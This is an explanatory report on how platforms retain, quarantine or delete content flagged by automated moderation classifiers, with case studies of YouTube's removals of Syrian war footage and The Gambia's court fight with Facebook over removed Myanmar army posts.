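# Deleting or Quarantining Content Flagged by Automated Safety Systems

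## What happens to content after an automated system flags it

Social media platforms, e-mail services and AI companies use automated systems to look for dangerous or forbidden material in what people post, send and type. Many of these systems rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores each item for danger or rule-breaking. The system flags any item that scores above a set threshold. A flag means only that the item probably breaks a rule. The company can then erase the item, lock a copy away, let outsiders study it, or leave it up behind a warning. Between January and March 2020, YouTube took down 6,111,008 videos, and automated systems had flagged 93.4% of them, according to *Video Unavailable*, a Human Rights Watch investigation into war-crimes evidence lost from social media.

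The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a December 2023 ruling, concerns one such video. The board hears appeals against moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings bind the company. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted footage of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, showing injured and lifeless people, including children, on the ground. Meta had recently lowered the threshold at which its graphic-violence classifier removed posts from Israel and Gaza, and its automated systems took the video down. The user appealed, but software rejected the appeal because the classifier's score indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. No person reviewed the video at either stage. After the board took the case, Meta looked again and could not be certain that the footage showed visible internal organs, which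 the rule forbids. The company restored the video with a warning screen and limited it to adults.

### Removal and deletion

Meta could put the video back because it still had a copy. Removal means taking an item out of public view or out of use, whether or not a copy survives. Deletion means erasing every copy the holder has, so that nobody can recover the item. The two look the same from outside. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts and videos that its reports had linked to and found that at least 619 were gone. The error messages, such as "Video unavailable", generally didn't show whether the platform or the uploader had taken the item down, or whether a copy remained on a server.

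Copies of removed content often remain, but outsiders have trouble finding out for how long. Meta told the Oversight Board in 2023 that it kept everything that violated its rules for one year before deleting it. In 2020, Facebook had told Human Rights Watch that the limit varied with the type of abuse, and Twitter had said only that it kept different information for different lengths of time. YouTube restored at least one item two years after taking it down. When a user deletes data from a Google account, Google aims to remove it from view immediately, but complete erasure from its servers generally takes around two months, and encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months. Google keeps some data longer to prevent fraud and abuse or to meet legal duties.

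An investigator can prevent deletion with a preservation order, a legal demand that the holder keep certain material until a court or investigator has dealt with it. But the investigator has to know the material existed. A European law enforcement officer who works on war crimes told Human Rights Watch that a post which was online for a while almost always leaves a trace, because other people refer to it. There is no such trace of a file that a filter blocks at upload. Platforms can also remove content within minutes of publication. The BBC used dummy accounts to upload four videos by Ihor Zakharenko, who had documented the bodies of 17 people killed in a suburb of Kyiv. Instagram removed three of the four within a minute and YouTube removed them within ten, according to The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes*. Outsiders have little chance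 of saving a copy in that time, so the platform may hold the only one left.

### The options, from least access to most

1. Immediate deletion. The holder erases every copy as soon as the system flags the item, and a mistaken flag becomes permanent.
2. Deletion after a fixed period. The item leaves public view at once and the copy follows later, as under Meta's one-year rule. Until then the company can still correct itself.
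3. A sealed archive. This is a store that opens only for stated purposes, to named people, with each access recorded; encryption and access logs can enforce those limits. The United Nations runs the records of the Rwanda war-crimes tribunal on similar lines, with a classification system that decides who may see what. Human Rights Watch wants an independent body to hold removed posts in the manner of a restricted-access research library.
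4. Researcher access. Vetted outsiders may study the material under conditions. In 2020 Tech Against Terrorism, a project launched by the UN Security Council, was planning a platform of verified terrorist material for technology companies, researchers and civil society groups only, with users' personal details untraceable.
5. Display behind a warning. Anyone old enough can click through. Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of moderation practice, call this soft moderation, as against the hard moderation that takes content away.

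Content restored behind a warning screen can still be restricted. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video behind one, it also barred the post from Instagram's recommendations. The Oversight Board objected that this reduced the reach of material that was already limited to adults and had been posted to raise awareness.

### Quarantine

In computer security, removing an item from use while keeping a copy under restricted access is called quarantine. In *Quarantining online hate speech*, Ullmann and Tomalin (2019) trace the practice to the aftermath of the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that hit the early internet in 1988. An e-mail filter moves a suspect message into a holding area, and how long it stays there depends on why the filter caught it. The default for malware is 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Quarantined email messages in EOP and Defender for Office 365*. Microsoft's *Manage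 quarantined messages and files as an admin* warns that the message is then deleted and can't be recovered. Before the message is deleted, an administrator can inspect it, and so can the recipient if the organisation's settings allow. Microsoft logs what either of them does with it. Antivirus software works similarly. Microsoft Defender holds a suspect file for 90 days by default, and Microsoft's instructions allow a user to restore it if they are certain it is harmless.

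A thirty-day quarantine suits e-mail because someone waiting for an invoice soon notices that it has not come, and the sender can usually send it again. Thirty days can be too short for war footage, because no recipient is waiting for it, the person who filmed it may be dead or offline, and the prosecutor who needs it may not open a case for years.

Ullmann and Tomalin proposed quarantining social media posts, in a different sense of the word. A classifier checks each post before it appears. If the post looks like hate speech, the platform holds it and sends the recipient an alert with the sender's name, the suspected type of abuse and a severity rating based on the classifier's confidence score. The recipient then decides whether to read the post and whether to let it appear. They note that if one neo-Nazi writes to another, both consent, and everyone who visits the page sees the post. One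 of their variants therefore shows the alert to every later reader as well. The hold is meant to spare the recipient and ends when the recipient decides, so it does little for an auditor or a court. Reddit uses the word in yet another sense. According to Singhal and colleagues, a quarantined Reddit community stays online behind a warning page.

### What a kept copy is for, and what it costs

A kept copy can be used for appeals, audits of the filter, evidence and research, which require very different retention periods. The copy is needed for an appeal only until the appeal is decided. Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), a response to another Oversight Board ruling, defends the company's ordinary retention periods partly on this ground and adds that they may often give investigators enough time to request the records.

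An audit is a review of flagged items to measure how often the filter was wrong. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish, for each of its rules, the number of automated removals and the share that human reviewers later reversed. Singhal and colleagues point out that a model's performance can fall significantly on material unlike its training data. A new war produces a lot of such material, so an error rate measured last year may not apply to this month's removals.

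Evidence of crimes needs the longest retention because investigations can start years later. In 2017 a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh to life in prison for taking part in the killing of seven captured Syrian soldiers on May 6, 2012. Investigators had found him in a video of the killings, which was still available because the New York Times published it in 2013. Swedish authorities began looking into Sakhanh only in 2016. If a platform had removed the only copy in 2012 and deleted it a year later, the video would have been gone for three years by then. Human Rights Watch counted at least ten war-crimes convictions in four European countries in cases that involved videos and photos shared on social media.

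Meta accepted part of this argument in 2023, when it committed to an approach that could keep potential evidence of atrocities for longer. The retention period and the test for keeping content are still not public. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (September 2026) criticizes Meta for publishing nothing to demonstrate its approach, although the company has briefed the board on it. The decision concerned two videos, one from a Tehran hospital and one from a Mashhad morgue, that Instagram wrongly removed during a crackdown on protesters. The board does not specify whether software or a person made the mistake.

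Research is the least urgent use and the most open-ended. Tech Against Terrorism wanted its collection for academic analysis and to help engineers build better classifiers, and neither purpose has a natural end date.

Keeping flagged content carries four risks: loss of privacy, theft, misuse by the holder or by a state, and harm to the people who have to view it. Conflict footage shows the dead, the wounded and the captured. Meta generally forbids posts that identify prisoners of war, but a stored copy still identifies them. Thieves might target a large store of such material, and a government might demand it, for instance to find out who filmed its police. For that reason, Human Rights Watch would put its proposed archive in a jurisdiction free of government interference and give it no automatic duty to notify law enforcement. It would also pay for a programme to treat trauma among the staff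 who sort the material.

Recognisable faces in flagged footage can be a reason to keep it as well as a reason to delete it. The user who posted the Mashhad morgue video told the Oversight Board that it was meant for people searching for the body of a loved one, so the faces had to be recognisable. This supports restricting access to archived footage more than keeping none, at least where the footage may show a crime. The same reasoning does not apply to an ordinary private photograph that a filter flagged by mistake.

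### What can survive without the content

The smallest record a holder can keep in place of the content is a hash, a short code computed from the file. Identical files produce the same hash, so a hash can show that a file has not changed. When European war-crimes investigators download a web page, they timestamp it and add a hash and a digital signature. This supports the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Platforms use hashes to find copies. By July 2020, an industry database set up by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube held more than 300,000 hashes of "terrorist" content, which member companies could use to block the same files at upload. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta instead used a matching bank to keep identical videos up with a warning.

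Nobody can rebuild a video from its hash, so an outsider who sees only the hash can't tell whether the file was propaganda or a news report about propaganda. Human Rights Watch makes this complaint about the industry database. It also reports that shortening or speeding up a video prevents a match, though perceptual hashes, which encode an image's visible features rather than its exact data, are built to tolerate some changes. If the platform has deleted the original, the hash is useful as evidence mainly for proving that a copy saved by someone else is the same file.

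Metadata, the information about an item such as its uploader, time and place, is very useful to investigators. Two investigators told Human Rights Watch that data on the users who posted the material was vital to their work, and that saving the content alone was not enough. Metadata alone is not enough either, because a name and a time do not show what happened in front of the camera. Storing metadata can also put users at risk, since the account name and location of someone who filmed a massacre under a dictatorship may be more dangerous to them than the footage.

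The holder can also keep the classifier's score and a record of which rule the system applied, what threshold was in force, whether a person reviewed the content, and how any appeal ended. With the threshold recorded, an auditor could identify the posts that Meta removed only because it had lowered the threshold in October 2023. The score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the classifier's confidence. In the Al-Shifa case that confidence was high but the removal was wrong, so an auditor who had only the score would have judged the removal correct.

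### Counting the mistakes afterwards

Suppose a platform checks 10 million items, of which 0.1% break the rules. Its filter catches 95% of the violating items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Break the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,950 | 59,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,940,050 | 9,940,550 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter wrongly flags only one harmless item in 200, but about 84% of its flags are false positives (49,950 out of 59,450) because harmless items outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Lowering the threshold raises that share. If the filter caught 98% of the bad items but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would find 300 more violations and make 49,950 more mistakes, and 91% of its flags would be wrong. A quarantine store filled by such a filter would hold mostly content belonging to people who had done nothing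 wrong, so keeping everything would mainly harm their privacy.

Suppose the platform deletes all 59,450 items immediately. It still knows how many items it flagged, but that number would be the same whether the filter was wrong 84% of the time or was perfect and caught 59,450 real violations. Nobody can tell which is true without looking at the items.

Appeals do not catch all mistaken removals. In the first quarter of 2020, Facebook took down 25.5 million pieces of content for graphic violence, and users appealed 479,700 of the removals, just under 2%. Facebook restored about a quarter of those, but it is unclear how many of the other 25 million were mistakes. For "terrorist propaganda", Human Rights Watch reports that Facebook restored 22,900 items after an appeal and 199,200 that nobody had appealed, which suggests that appeals can miss most errors.

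The platform could audit its filter without keeping everything. If it saved a random 1,000 of the 59,450 flagged items and had people check them, it could estimate the share of false positives to within about 2.5 percentage points. To estimate what the filter missed, it would need a separate, much larger sample of unflagged items, since only about one in 20,000 of those breaks the rules. Sampling is unlikely to help the prosecutor, who needs one particular video, because the chance that it is among the 1,000 is under 2%.

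## Syrian war videos removed by YouTube

Syrians' footage of the civil war that began in 2011 runs longer than the war itself, and most of it went to YouTube. Keith Hiatt of Benetech, a nonprofit that makes software for human rights investigators, estimated that the site had 4 million Syria-related videos, according to the Benton Institute's *Erasing History*. Large documentation groups downloaded what they needed and shared copies with each other. Journalists and small groups often lacked the means to do that, so for some videos YouTube held the only copy.

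In June 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find violent extremist videos. YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online*, published on August 1, gave the first results. In one month the company had more than doubled the number of videos it removed for violent extremism, and over 75% of them had come down before any person flagged them. By then, people documenting the Syrian war were also losing videos. WITNESS (2017), a group that trains people to use video as human rights evidence, first heard about these losses from its partners in July and reported that the removals then increased "exponentially".

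### What disappeared in the summer of 2017

The Violations Documentation Center, which Syrian human rights advocates founded in 2011, lost a channel with more than 32,000 videos. It later regained access, but the channel initially stayed closed to the public. Orient News, a Syrian opposition site, appears to have lost its whole account, according to Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'*. The Qasioun News Agency, an activist group with dozens of correspondents in Syria, temporarily lost more than 6,000 videos. Airwars, which tracks the effect of air strikes on civilians, also temporarily lost around a dozen.

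YouTube removed whole channels under an existing rule that three violations within three months could close a channel. When people did most of the flagging, an old video usually stayed up if nobody complained about it. The new system also checked videos that had been online for years, so a channel could collect three violations almost at once. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, told The New York Times that he got a warning about a video he had uploaded in 2013 (*YouTube removes videos showing atrocities in Syria*).

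The rule puts large archives at particular risk. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless video in 10,000, it will flag about three on a channel with 32,000 harmless videos, which is enough to close the channel.

Reports disagree about how many channels YouTube closed. In September 2017 Hadi Al Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which saves copies of war footage, said YouTube had closed about 180 since June. He had reviewed around 900 groups and individuals, according to Arab News' *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content*. The Benton Institute's summary says about 900 channels disappeared within a few days, and The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* says YouTube shut down 900 groups and individuals. These reports probably mistook the number Al Khatib reviewed for the number YouTube closed.

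The Syrian Archive negotiated with YouTube and by September had secured the return of about 20 channels, which held some 400,000 videos. YouTube was still deciding whether to restore another 150,000. By March 2021 the group had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021).

Users without such help had mixed results. Airwars complained on Twitter, and YouTube restored its videos with an over-18 restriction. Middle East Eye used the ordinary appeal process for a video that appeared to show Egyptian soldiers carrying out extrajudicial killings. YouTube replied that it had reviewed the video again and found that it broke the rules.

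### Why Al-Mutez Billah's channel stayed down

Al-Mutez Billah was a citizen journalist whose YouTube page held videos of air strikes and jihadist takeovers. The Islamic State executed him for this work when he was 21. Three years later, in 2017, YouTube's automated software took the page down, and nobody could get it restored because its owner was dead. YouTube also closed Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently that year, a page co-founded by his friend Sarmad Jilane, but the Syrian Archive helped to get it restored.

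To appeal a removal, the person who posted the video must be able to read the notice, log in and object. In a war, people are commonly killed, arrested or cut off from e-mail, and *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, 2019) calls restoration nearly impossible when any of these has happened to the person who posted the video.

Other people who need a video can't appeal on the uploader's behalf. Christoph Koettl, then an analyst at Amnesty International, received a link to a YouTube video that his source said showed an extrajudicial killing in Nigeria. The video was gone by the time he clicked the link, and YouTube told him it could not restore the video. A spokesperson told The Intercept that in such cases the company has to respect the original poster's wishes, even if a human rights group identifies the video as possible evidence.

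This rule is reasonable when the poster took the video down, perhaps to protect the people in it, but it makes much less sense when YouTube removed the video and the poster is dead. Keeping the files longer would have solved the problem in Al-Mutez Billah's case only if YouTube had also allowed a friend, an archive or an investigator to ask for them.

### Why the filter confuses documentation with propaganda

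To train a classifier to detect extremist videos, a company collects many examples that it considers extremist, such as Islamic State releases. The classifier learns which features tend to distinguish them from other videos. Those features may well include weapons, ruins and bodies, which are also common in footage from people documenting the Syrian war.

Sometimes the two kinds of video are identical. Some of WITNESS's partners collect extremist videos for use in court, so the same execution video can appear on a killer's channel and on a monitor's. Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, defended the company by telling The Intercept that a clip of a terrorist attack may be news reporting when a journalist uploads it and glorification of violence when a different user does. YouTube's rule therefore depends on who posted the clip and why, which a classifier that looks only at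 the images cannot determine.

Uploaders could supply some of this context themselves. Groups worried about removal were advised to describe the events in the video's summary and tags, and to say why they were publishing it. That may help with new uploads, but nobody could add a description to Al-Mutez Billah's.

Other mistakes are harder to explain. Three of the videos that Airwars lost were aerial footage of air strikes, released by the Pentagon and containing nothing graphic. US Central Command had some of the same videos as Airwars on its page, and those copies stayed up. Outsiders can't find out what triggered the classifier because, as Al Jaloud and colleagues point out, the companies keep their models and training data secret.

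It is also unclear how many of the mistakes the classifier made alone. A YouTube spokeswoman told Middle East Eye that the machines only flagged videos and that trained specialists decided what to remove. YouTube told The New York Times that most videos still went through human review, but that the technology might remove some automatically. If people reviewed most of the videos, they must have approved many of the wrong flags.

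YouTube's reviewers had made this kind of mistake before. O'Neill reports in *YouTube bans channel that documented ISIS war crimes* that the company closed "Deir ez-Zor is dying silently", a channel that showed the aftermath of Islamic State massacres. This was apparently in 2015, two years before the new machine learning system made such removals far more frequent.

### Measuring the loss

Two organisations have measured how much is missing by checking whether items they already knew about were still online. Between January 2007 and February 2020, Human Rights Watch cited 5,396 posts and videos on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in its publications to support allegations of abuse, mostly in the last five of those years. It tried all the links in April 2020. The Syrian Archive downloads copies from more than 3,500 sources and compares its collection with what is still on the platforms. Its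 parent organisation, Mnemonic, does the same for Yemen.

| Who checked, and when | What they checked | Items | No longer available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, April 2020 | Posts and videos cited in its reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, June 2020 | YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, June 2020 | Tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
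| Yemeni Archive, June 2020 | YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, June 2020 | Tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

In March 2021, Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic told AFP that almost a quarter of the Syrian collection was no longer on YouTube. Al Jaloud and colleagues had earlier reported that 206,077 videos were lost between 2011 and May 2019. That figure covers only videos that document rights violations, so the increase to 361,061 a year later may partly reflect a broader count.

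None of these figures measures the filter's error rate, because uploaders also delete videos or make them private. In September 2015, for example, the US-led coalition against the Islamic State posted a video of what its caption called a strike on a car-bomb factory near Mosul. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, recognised the buildings as his and his brother's homes. The strike had killed four members of his family. After the journalist Azmat Khan asked about the video in November 2016, the coalition took it down, and two months later it began removing all its air-strike videos from YouTube. A check like the Syrian Archive's would count those videos as missing, although no filter was involved.

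The checks also leave out any video that YouTube removed and restored before the day of the check. More importantly, the table includes only items that stayed online long enough for someone to cite or copy them, so videos that a filter caught before anyone saw them are in neither the total nor the missing share.

YouTube's own figures suggest that there are many such videos. It removed roughly 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020. Automated systems had flagged 93.4% of them, and 49.9% of those flagged, about 2.85 million, were removed before anyone viewed them. Most of these probably had nothing to do with war, since the 49.9% covers every kind of violation, and spam, misleading videos and scams made up 37% of all removals that quarter. But violent or graphic content made up 11.4% of removals, and promotion of violence and violent extremism another 4.2%, which together come to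 about 950,000 videos. Only YouTube could have checked how many of those showed a crime and how many had never been viewed.

### What the footage is worth to a court

On August 15, 2017, two weeks after YouTube published its first results, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in an armed group in eastern Libya. It accused him of murdering 33 people in seven incidents in and around Benghazi. The court relied largely on seven videos of the killings that had circulated on social media. Human Rights Watch describes the case as the first in which such videos played a key role in triggering an ICC investigation into particular crimes.

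Besides the videos, the International Criminal Court (2017) lists witness interviews, internal orders and reports by outside organisations as evidence. Opinio Juris' *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017) points out that the warrant places the first video on Facebook and the other six only on "social media". The warrant therefore does not show that YouTube in particular was holding evidence. Al-Werfalli was still a fugitive in 2020, so no trial had tested the videos by then.

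Even so, a better classifier would still remove some evidence that prosecutors need. Al-Werfalli's own unit had posted some of the videos. A platform that removed a unit's recordings of its own executions as glorification of violence would be applying its rules correctly, but a prosecutor would still lose the evidence. Investigators distinguish lead evidence, which indicates that a crime took place, from linkage evidence, which connects a suspect to it. Videos that perpetrators film and publish themselves can be excellent linkage evidence, even though extremism filters are supposed to catch them.

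The ICC had this footage because its investigators were following the killings as they happened and saved the videos. They usually arrive years later. They also cannot issue their own subpoenas or search warrants, so they depend heavily on public material.

National prosecutors can demand records from a platform and use them to check a defendant's account, as in the Swedish case against Haisam Omar Sakhanh. Sakhanh claimed that the captured soldiers he helped to kill had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, searched for Sakhanh's name and found YouTube videos of him in the battle that came before the killings. He then obtained the upload times from YouTube, and data from a deleted Facebook account on which Sakhanh's group had announced its attack. The resulting timeline left no more than 48 hours for the battle, the supposed trial and the executions.

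A video can also be useful as evidence alongside hundreds of others. Stephen Rapp, a former US ambassador for war crimes, told PBS News Hour in September 2017 that prosecutors need to see the whole pattern of attacks on Syrian hospitals to show that the attacks were intentional. The bombing of a single hospital could be an accident. Al Jaloud and colleagues counted 381 videos of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities among those lost.

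### The case for removing videos quickly

YouTube was under heavy pressure to remove extremist videos. In March 2017, major companies pulled their advertising after finding their ads beside such videos. In September, the British prime minister, Theresa May, demanded that platforms take extremist content down within two hours. Human reviewers could not have done this alone. Users uploaded 400 hours of video every minute, or 576,000 hours a day, and watching one day's uploads would have taken 72,000 people eight hours each.

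The new system made removal faster. In early 2017, only 8% of the violent extremist videos YouTube removed had fewer than ten views at the time of removal. After the change, more than half did, according to Fortune (2018). Faster removal is a success for people worried about recruitment, but it left investigators almost no chance to save a copy.

Even people who needed the footage saw benefits. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which collects videos of possible war crimes, criticised the removals but acknowledged that the system had significantly reduced the number of videos promoting violence (SJAC 2017). Attorps told The Intercept that the removals worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen. Human Rights Watch agrees that companies should promptly remove content that could incite violence, but objects that they don't preserve it where investigators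 can reach it.

In 2017, YouTube told its critics that the technology would improve with time and that it quickly reinstated videos when someone pointed out a mistake. The large number of restored videos supports the second claim for owners who could reach the company. YouTube also said its systems were more accurate than humans "in many cases" at flagging videos for removal. Outsiders could not check this because, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues, no major platform published its error rate. The company reported in *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online* that by late 2017 its staff had reviewed over a million videos to produce training examples for the system.

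According to the same post, YouTube kept some controversial religious and supremacist videos online instead of removing them, partly to preserve "a historical record". It put them behind a warning, without recommendations, comments or advertising. Only videos that did not break YouTube's rules qualified, so war footage that the filter had classified as extremist was excluded unless someone first got that classification reversed.

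### Later removals

The losses continued after 2017. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that, according to Amnesty International, had killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been on YouTube for several years, but it was gone when he tried to watch it again the next day. YouTube did not give him a copy, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had one.

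In March 2020, YouTube announced that its systems would begin removing some content without human review because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The company later acknowledged that it was removing more videos that might not break its rules. That June, Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib, began receiving automated e-mails about his recordings of protests, attacks and daily life. He had lost more than a dozen videos by the time he spoke to a reporter for a story in the Taipei Times (2020).

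In the most prominent recent case, which had a different cause, YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups in October 2025: Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 videos on the three channels. They included an analysis of the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh and testimony from Palestinians who described torture by Israeli forces. The groups had submitted much of their evidence to the ICC, according to Mondoweiss' *YouTube and Big Tech censorship threatens global accountability, Palestinian rights groups say* (2025).

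YouTube confirmed that it had closed the accounts because of US sanctions, not because a filter had flagged the videos. The State Department had sanctioned the three groups in September over their work with the ICC on cases against Israeli officials. Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights, argued that the law behind the sanctions specifically exempts information, including videos. JURIST's *Rights organizations condemn US sanctions on Palestinian human rights groups* (2025) describes a joint statement by 78 rights organisations condemning the sanctions themselves.

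The groups had received a different explanation. Al-Haq received a notice about content that "violates our guidelines", and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights also reported being told that it had broken the Community Guidelines. Al Mezan received no warning. Anyone relying on Al-Haq's notice would have counted the removed videos as ordinary rule violations.

Some of the videos survive on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, Facebook or Vimeo, and those the groups made for other YouTube channels stayed up. There is no public index of the three channels' videos, and many appear to be unavailable anywhere else online.

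## Myanmar, Meta and removed posts that outsiders could not obtain

People looking for a removed Syrian video often couldn't tell whether YouTube still had a copy. In 2018, however, when Facebook removed hundreds of accounts and pages linked to the Myanmar army's persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, it announced that it was keeping the removed content. The Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, then spent three years in an American court trying to obtain it.

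### The accounts Facebook removed

In 2016 and 2017 the Myanmar army committed mass killings and rape against the Rohingya and destroyed their homes in what it called clearance operations. Facebook was then the country's main source of online news. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), recounts how officials used it to turn the public against the Rohingya. In a 2012 post, the president's spokesman called them terrorists and said that troops would "completely destroy them". He later deleted the post, but UN investigators could still quote it.

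In August 2018 Facebook admitted that it had been too slow to act. That month it removed 18 Facebook accounts, one Instagram account and 52 pages, which almost 12 million people followed, and banned the commander-in-chief of the armed forces. In October and December it removed another 425 pages, 17 groups, 135 Facebook accounts and 15 Instagram accounts, according to the court in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc* (2021).

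Many of the pages looked harmless, with names such as "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually". Facebook removed them after an internal investigation concluded that the army secretly ran them, which the company calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A classifier looking at one post at a time would probably have missed most of them. Later, in April 2020, Facebook removed a network that it attributed to members of the Myanmar police. Many of that network's pages and accounts had stirred up hatred of the Rohingya before, during and after the 2017 violence, according to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020).

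### The Gambia's request and the Stored Communications Act

The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. The Gambia needed evidence of genocidal intent and expected to find some in what Myanmar officials had written on Facebook. In June 2020 it applied to a federal court in Washington under a law that lets American judges order a company to produce documents for a foreign or international tribunal. The Gambia wanted posts and private messages from accounts linked to Myanmar officials, the records of Facebook's investigation, and testimony from a company representative.

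Facebook replied that the request was too burdensome and that the Stored Communications Act prohibited it from complying. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to protect e-mail and other private electronic messages, which existing law did not cover. The Act bars providers from knowingly disclosing protected messages to any person or entity unless an exception applies. American authorities can compel disclosure if they follow the Act's procedures, but The Gambia was a foreign state with a civil subpoena.

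The Act protects messages in "electronic storage", which means either temporary storage while a message is in transit or storage "for purposes of backup protection". Both sides agreed that the first meaning did not apply, so the judge had to decide whether the copies Facebook kept after removing the accounts were backups. Neither the judge nor the parties knew of any court that had decided this question before.

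Facebook had removed the content but kept the files on the same servers in the same format. Both judges in the case nonetheless describe the content as deleted.

Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled for The Gambia on September 22, 2021. He reasoned that once the provider has removed the original, the remaining copy is no longer a backup, so the Act no longer protects it. He ordered Facebook to hand over the public and private content and any unprivileged records of its investigation. He refused only the request for testimony. Withholding the content, he wrote, would be "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide", a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

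Facebook objected that the order "renders meaningless the rights of billions of internet users", as the legal news service Mealey's (2021) reported. On December 3, Judge James Boasberg agreed with the company and overturned the part of the order that covered private pages and messages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out his reasons:

1. In ordinary English a backup is a copy or reserve that someone keeps in case of loss, and nothing in the Act requires the original to survive. Facebook had kept its copies in case an international body lawfully demanded them or a user won an appeal.
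2. Under Faruqui's reading, a provider could switch the Act off. It could close anyone's account and then give that person's messages to a government or a private company.
3. A 1986 congressional report expected the Act to protect the copy that an e-mail service keeps after a user deletes a message. It would make little sense for that protection to end because the provider, and not the user, had removed it.

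The first reason is open to dispute. South Carolina's highest court had read "backup" to imply that another copy exists. Facebook's files had never moved, so one could say the company had hidden the originals and made no backup. The second reason is much stronger. The Gambia wanted the messages of suspected war criminals, but the rule it asked for would have applied to every user whose account Facebook had closed, rightly or wrongly.

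The Gambia tried again with two narrower arguments, both based on the claim that the Act protects only "users". It said that foreign officials do not fit the legal definition of a user, and that people banned for breaking Facebook's terms are no longer authorised users. Boasberg rejected both arguments in March 2022, in *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), noting that the ban on disclosure does not mention users. The argument about banned users would again have let a provider decide whether the Act's protection applied, since a provider decides whom to ban.

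### What The Gambia and the United Nations received

By November 2021, 17 months after The Gambia's application, Facebook had committed to producing the public posts and their metadata. The company, now Meta, has since confirmed "disclosures of public information to The Gambia". An agreement in January 2023 partly settled the dispute over posts and the internal investigation, according to Mealey's (2023). A second agreement that August closed the case, as Mealey's reported in *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar’s Acts Of Genocide* (2023). It is unclear whether The Gambia received any of the investigation records. After Boasberg's rulings, no order required Meta to hand over private messages.

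The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body, received far more without a court order. The Human Rights Council set it up in 2018 to collect evidence and prepare files for criminal prosecutions. Facebook preserved some of the content at the IIMM's request, and by late 2021 the company had sent it about 1.5 million pages of documents in 13 batches. The IIMM cannot put Myanmar on trial, but it can share its findings with courts.

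IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) shows some of what investigators can do with removed content. The mechanism studied posts made between July and December 2017 on 43 of the pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. It found 10,485 items containing hate speech, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech*, or about 57 a day. Some of the pages were about celebrity news and popular culture.

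The mechanism concluded that all 43 pages belonged to one network with clear ties to the army. Anyone watching in 2017 could have noticed that several pages posted the same material within minutes of each other. But the mechanism also found that pages shared creators, administrators or editors, and often posted from the same IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Ordinary readers can't see that information, so it almost certainly came from Facebook's records. Saved copies of the hateful posts would not have shown who was behind them.

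The Gambia drew on this analysis when it argued that the army had deliberately spread hate speech on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. At the hearings in January 2026, its lawyers also cited a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier said his side would clear the villages and had the guns and bullets to do it (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*).

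On November 19, 2026, the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reports that this was the first such finding against a state in the court's 80-year history. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the judges held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts.

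It is hard to say how much the removed posts mattered to this result. IIMM's account of the case, *ICJ*, says the judges gave considerable weight to the mechanism's witness statements and to six of the nine analytical reports it had shared with the two sides. The nine included the report on Facebook, but *ICJ* does not name the six. The Gambia evidently did not need the private messages to prove that the state was responsible. A prosecutor who has to connect a particular officer to a particular order might need them much more.

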